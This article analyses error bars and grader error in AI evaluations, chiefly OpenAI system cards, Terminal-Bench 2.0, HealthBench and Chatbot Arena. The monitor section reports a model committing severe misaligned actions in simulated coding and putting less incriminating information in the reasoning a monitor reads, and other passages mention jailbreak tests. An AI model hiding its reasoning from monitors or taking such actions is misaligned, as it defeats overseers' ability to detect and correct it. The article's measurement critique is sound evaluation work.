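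Companies may calculate error bars that they don't publish. Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, wrote in a comment quoted in *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025) that the company measures them internally. He blamed their absence from publications partly on convention and laziness, but also said they are hard to explain. In his example, a test has three topics, 150 questions, ten answers to each question and one trained model, so even the sample size is ambiguous. At a score of 80%, the 95% interval is ±2.0 points if the sample size is 1,500 answers and ±6.4 points if it is 150 questions.

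### OpenAI's warning about tight intervals

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, published with the model in August 2025, describes the model's tests and safeguards. For the tests of dangerous capabilities, OpenAI calculated 95% intervals by keeping the problems fixed and resampling the model's attempts at each one. It warned that this method does not capture all the variation between problems and "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals".

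Suppose a model makes four attempts at each of 100 problems, passing 70 problems every time and failing the other 30 every time. Resampling the attempts within each problem always gives 70%, so the interval has zero width. An interval that accounted for the sampling of problems would extend 9.0 points on either side.

The zero-width interval may be wrong even for those 100 problems. A model with a 90% chance of passing a problem will pass all four attempts 66% of the time, and the bootstrap then treats success on that problem as certain. With k attempts at a problem and a true pass rate of p, the average result has a variance of p(1 − p)/k. The bootstrap uses the observed pass rate instead of p, and on average it gives

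(k − 1)/k × p(1 − p)/k

The standard error is about 29% too small with two attempts, 13% too small with four, and 5% too small with ten. Even with ten attempts, it omits the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

OpenAI wrote that the method can underestimate uncertainty "for very small datasets". Leaving out the choice of problems makes the interval too narrow by the same proportion for large datasets, because the variance from choosing problems and the variance from reruns shrink at the same rate as problems are added. Wang's figures imply that the rerun-only interval for SWE-bench Verified, with its 500 tasks, is about 40% too narrow. With only 50 tasks, it would still be about 40% too narrow, although the missing part would be larger in percentage points.

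The same card contains results from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. SecureBio ran a virology test ten times and reported a score of 41.4 ± 1.7% for GPT-5, where 1.7 is the standard deviation between runs. Counting only variation between runs, the standard error of the ten-run average is 1.7/√10, or 0.54 points. If the test has about 350 questions, like the virology set OpenAI used, including uncertainty from the choice of questions raises the standard error to about 2.1 points, roughly four times as large.

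### What later cards changed

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, repeats the explanation and the warning word for word. By March 2026, OpenAI had removed both from the start of its capabilities assessment. Neither appears there in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) or its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September.

OpenAI may have removed the paragraph without changing its method. The GPT-6 Astra card gives 95% intervals for some jailbreak tests, in which attackers try to get harmful help from the model, but does not explain how OpenAI calculated them. It also describes a drop in one image-safety score as not statistically significant, without naming the statistical test used. OpenAI published the later *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, so these earlier cards may not reflect its current practice.

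### Terminal-Bench 2.0

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has AI agents attempt 89 tasks on a computer's command line, and programs rather than an LLM judge test whether they succeeded. The leaderboard's intervals include only the variation between repeated attempts at the same tasks, so they can still leave out a lot of uncertainty.

Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models. Each model had run with several of six harnesses, the software that supplies an agent's system prompt and tools and controls its loop of actions. The published intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking. When Messing widened the intervals to account for the choice of tasks and harness, they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

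Some harnesses suit particular models better than others. Messing estimated that this interaction has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If the effects on two models are independent, they give the gap between their scores a standard deviation of √2 × 3.5, or 4.9 points. If the evaluation uses only one harness, the 95% interval for the gap would extend at least 9.7 points on either side, before adding uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

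The four published separations could still be real differences on those 89 tasks with that harness. If neighbouring models were equally good, rerun noise alone would rarely separate even one pair. But comparing models on command-line work in general requires including uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and usually from the harness. Messing advises readers to treat rerun-only intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

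The width of the larger interval depends on which alternatives the analyst accepts as comparable. Messing also tested four wordings of the prompt for MMLU, which is scored against an answer key. The wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance of the average. A fifth prompt didn't ask for a letter, and many of the responses broke off early. Marking these wrong would have raised the share due to prompts to 70%. Messing excluded that prompt because it didn't meet the answer-format requirement. Excluding it makes more sense than widening every interval to allow for it.

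### How OpenAI's cards treat grader error

Many tests in OpenAI's system cards use automated graders. This table separates what OpenAI reports about each grader from what it includes in the interval:

| Test | System card | Grading | Published interval | Check on the grader | Grader error in the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biological risk questions | GPT-5 | o1-preview, with detailed rubrics | 95%, from repeated attempts | Agreement with one expert, no figure | Only errors that vary between attempts |
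| Text jailbreaks | GPT-5.2 | Automated policy graders | None | Some failures blamed on graders, no rate | No interval |
| Image safety | GPT-5.2 | Grader not described | None | Review found wrongly flagged responses, no rate | No interval |
| Translated MMLU | GPT-5.2 | A model extracts the answers | None | Not reported | No interval |
| Harmful stereotypes | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | None | Ratings "consistent with human ratings", no figure | No interval |
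| HealthBench | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-6 Astra | A checklist for each conversation | None | Not reported | No interval |
| Static jailbreaks | GPT-6 Astra | Not stated | 95%, method not stated | Not reported | Not stated |
| Misaligned actions in simulated coding | GPT-6 Astra | An automated monitor | None stated with the counts | Some false positives, no rate | No interval |

Where an entry says "not reported", OpenAI or the benchmark's makers may have measured the grader's error elsewhere. None of these entries means that OpenAI measured the error and found it to be zero.

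The jailbreak result for GPT-5.2 shows why a grader error rate would help. GPT-5.2 Instant responded acceptably in 87.8% of cases, compared with 97.6% for GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI investigated and attributed some of the failures to grader errors and the rest to what appeared to be a real decline, but did not give the proportions. If a third of the failures were grader errors, the corrected score would be 91.9%, but GPT-5.1 Instant's score might also need correcting.

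OpenAI has sometimes repaired or dropped a test after finding a grading fault. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI said it planned to leave out two tests of whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, partly because the monitor and the answer grader checked for different things. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a cybersecurity benchmark, could not reliably identify which source files caused a vulnerability, so it added an agent that investigates the cause of each vulnerability. Such repairs follow JCGM's rule of correcting a known error instead of widening the interval to cover it.

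Lee and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Fiedler measured judge error against human labels or an answer key and included it in their intervals, but they did so in papers testing correction methods, not in regular reports of benchmark scores. L2-Bench only warns readers that its intervals omit judge error. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 review, finds that evaluators have adopted the available statistical methods unevenly.

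### HealthBench and answer length

OpenAI reported GPT-5.2 Thinking's score on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, as 0.633379, without an interval. If each conversation's score lies between 0 and 1, the choice of conversations alone could give a 95% interval of up to ±1.4 percentage points. The fourth and later decimal places are therefore of little use for predicting how the model would score on similar conversations.

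Long answers have more chances to satisfy a checklist, so OpenAI adjusts more recent HealthBench scores for length. It subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. OpenAI publishes both versions in the GPT-6 Astra card:

| Model | Average length, characters | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
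| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.5 has the highest score of the three models before the penalty and the lowest after it. The penalty is part of the score's definition, and OpenAI states it precisely, so it doesn't belong in the interval. But a reader who wants to know which model gives better medical answers needs evidence that the penalty is about right.

OpenAI also revised Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publishing the card because it had misconfigured the test. Confidence intervals are not meant to cover that kind of mistake.

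### A monitor for rare misbehaviour

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated the model's behaviour on 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to earlier models. An automated monitor flagged severe misaligned behaviour in 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a reduction of 53%. Treating the flags as independent random events gives a 95% interval for the reduction of about 30% to 69%.

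That interval does not include systematic errors by the monitor. Because the behaviour is so rare, even a tiny false-positive rate can distort the estimated reduction. If the monitor wrongly flagged 20 responses from each model, its specificity would still be about 99.96%, but only 14 of Astra's flags and 53 of Sol's would be correct, and the true reduction would be 74%.

The reduction could look too large if the monitor catches a smaller share of Astra's severe actions than of Sol's. The monitor judges a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before acting. In the same card, OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in that reasoning. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's severe actions but only 60% of Astra's, with no false positives, the corrected counts would be about 91 and 57, a reduction of 38%.

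These rates are only examples. The monitor could explain the whole difference only if it were less than half as sensitive to Astra's misbehaviour as to Sol's. Other tests also favoured Astra. In simulated office work, for example, it caused unintended harmful outcomes in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for Sol. The direction of the change is therefore more certain than its size. To measure the size, people would have to check samples of both models' flagged and unflagged responses.

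### Ranges for refused questions

OpenAI does report the effect of one processing choice on its biology tests. A model may refuse to answer a question even though it knows the answer, so marking every refusal wrong could understate its ability. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI therefore also gives a score that counts refusals as correct:

| Test | Questions | Refusals not counted as correct | Refusals counted as correct | Threshold for concern |
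|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

These ranges work like the bounds for answers that an extraction program cannot read. Only the tacit-knowledge range crosses its threshold. Item-sampling intervals would extend at most 12 points either side of one of its scores and 8 points either side of the other, so the two intervals would lie entirely on opposite sides of 80%. An evaluator who published only one score with its interval could have seemed confident that the result was above the threshold or below it, depending on which score they chose. OpenAI uses the higher score to be cautious.

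On ProtocolQA, which asks models to find errors in laboratory procedures, the choice of questions matters more. Both scores are below the 54% threshold, but an item-sampling interval for the higher one could extend to about 55%. The threshold is itself an estimate from 19 scientists, and OpenAI compares the score with it as if it were exact.

### Publishing the best of many scores

An interval can also mislead if a developer tests many versions of a model and publishes only the highest score. Singh and colleagues reported in 2025 that 27 private versions of Llama 4 had competed on Chatbot Arena before its release. If all 27 were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the highest would on average be about two standard deviations above the true value. An ordinary interval around that score does not account for this selection.

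Messing estimated how many Elo points a developer could gain this way, first with the 163 votes per model typical of the data and then with 3,464, the median on the live leaderboard at a model's launch:

| Who decides each comparison | Gain with about 163 votes | Gain with 3,464 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 | 10 |
| One LLM judge with one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Three LLM judges with five prompts each | 32 | 7 |

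More votes remove most of the gain when the voters are human, but most of it remains with a single judge and prompt, because a developer can still exploit errors that the judge repeats across comparisons. The projection for three judges assumes that averaging removes much of this error, without a test of whether the judges share a preference that human voters lack.
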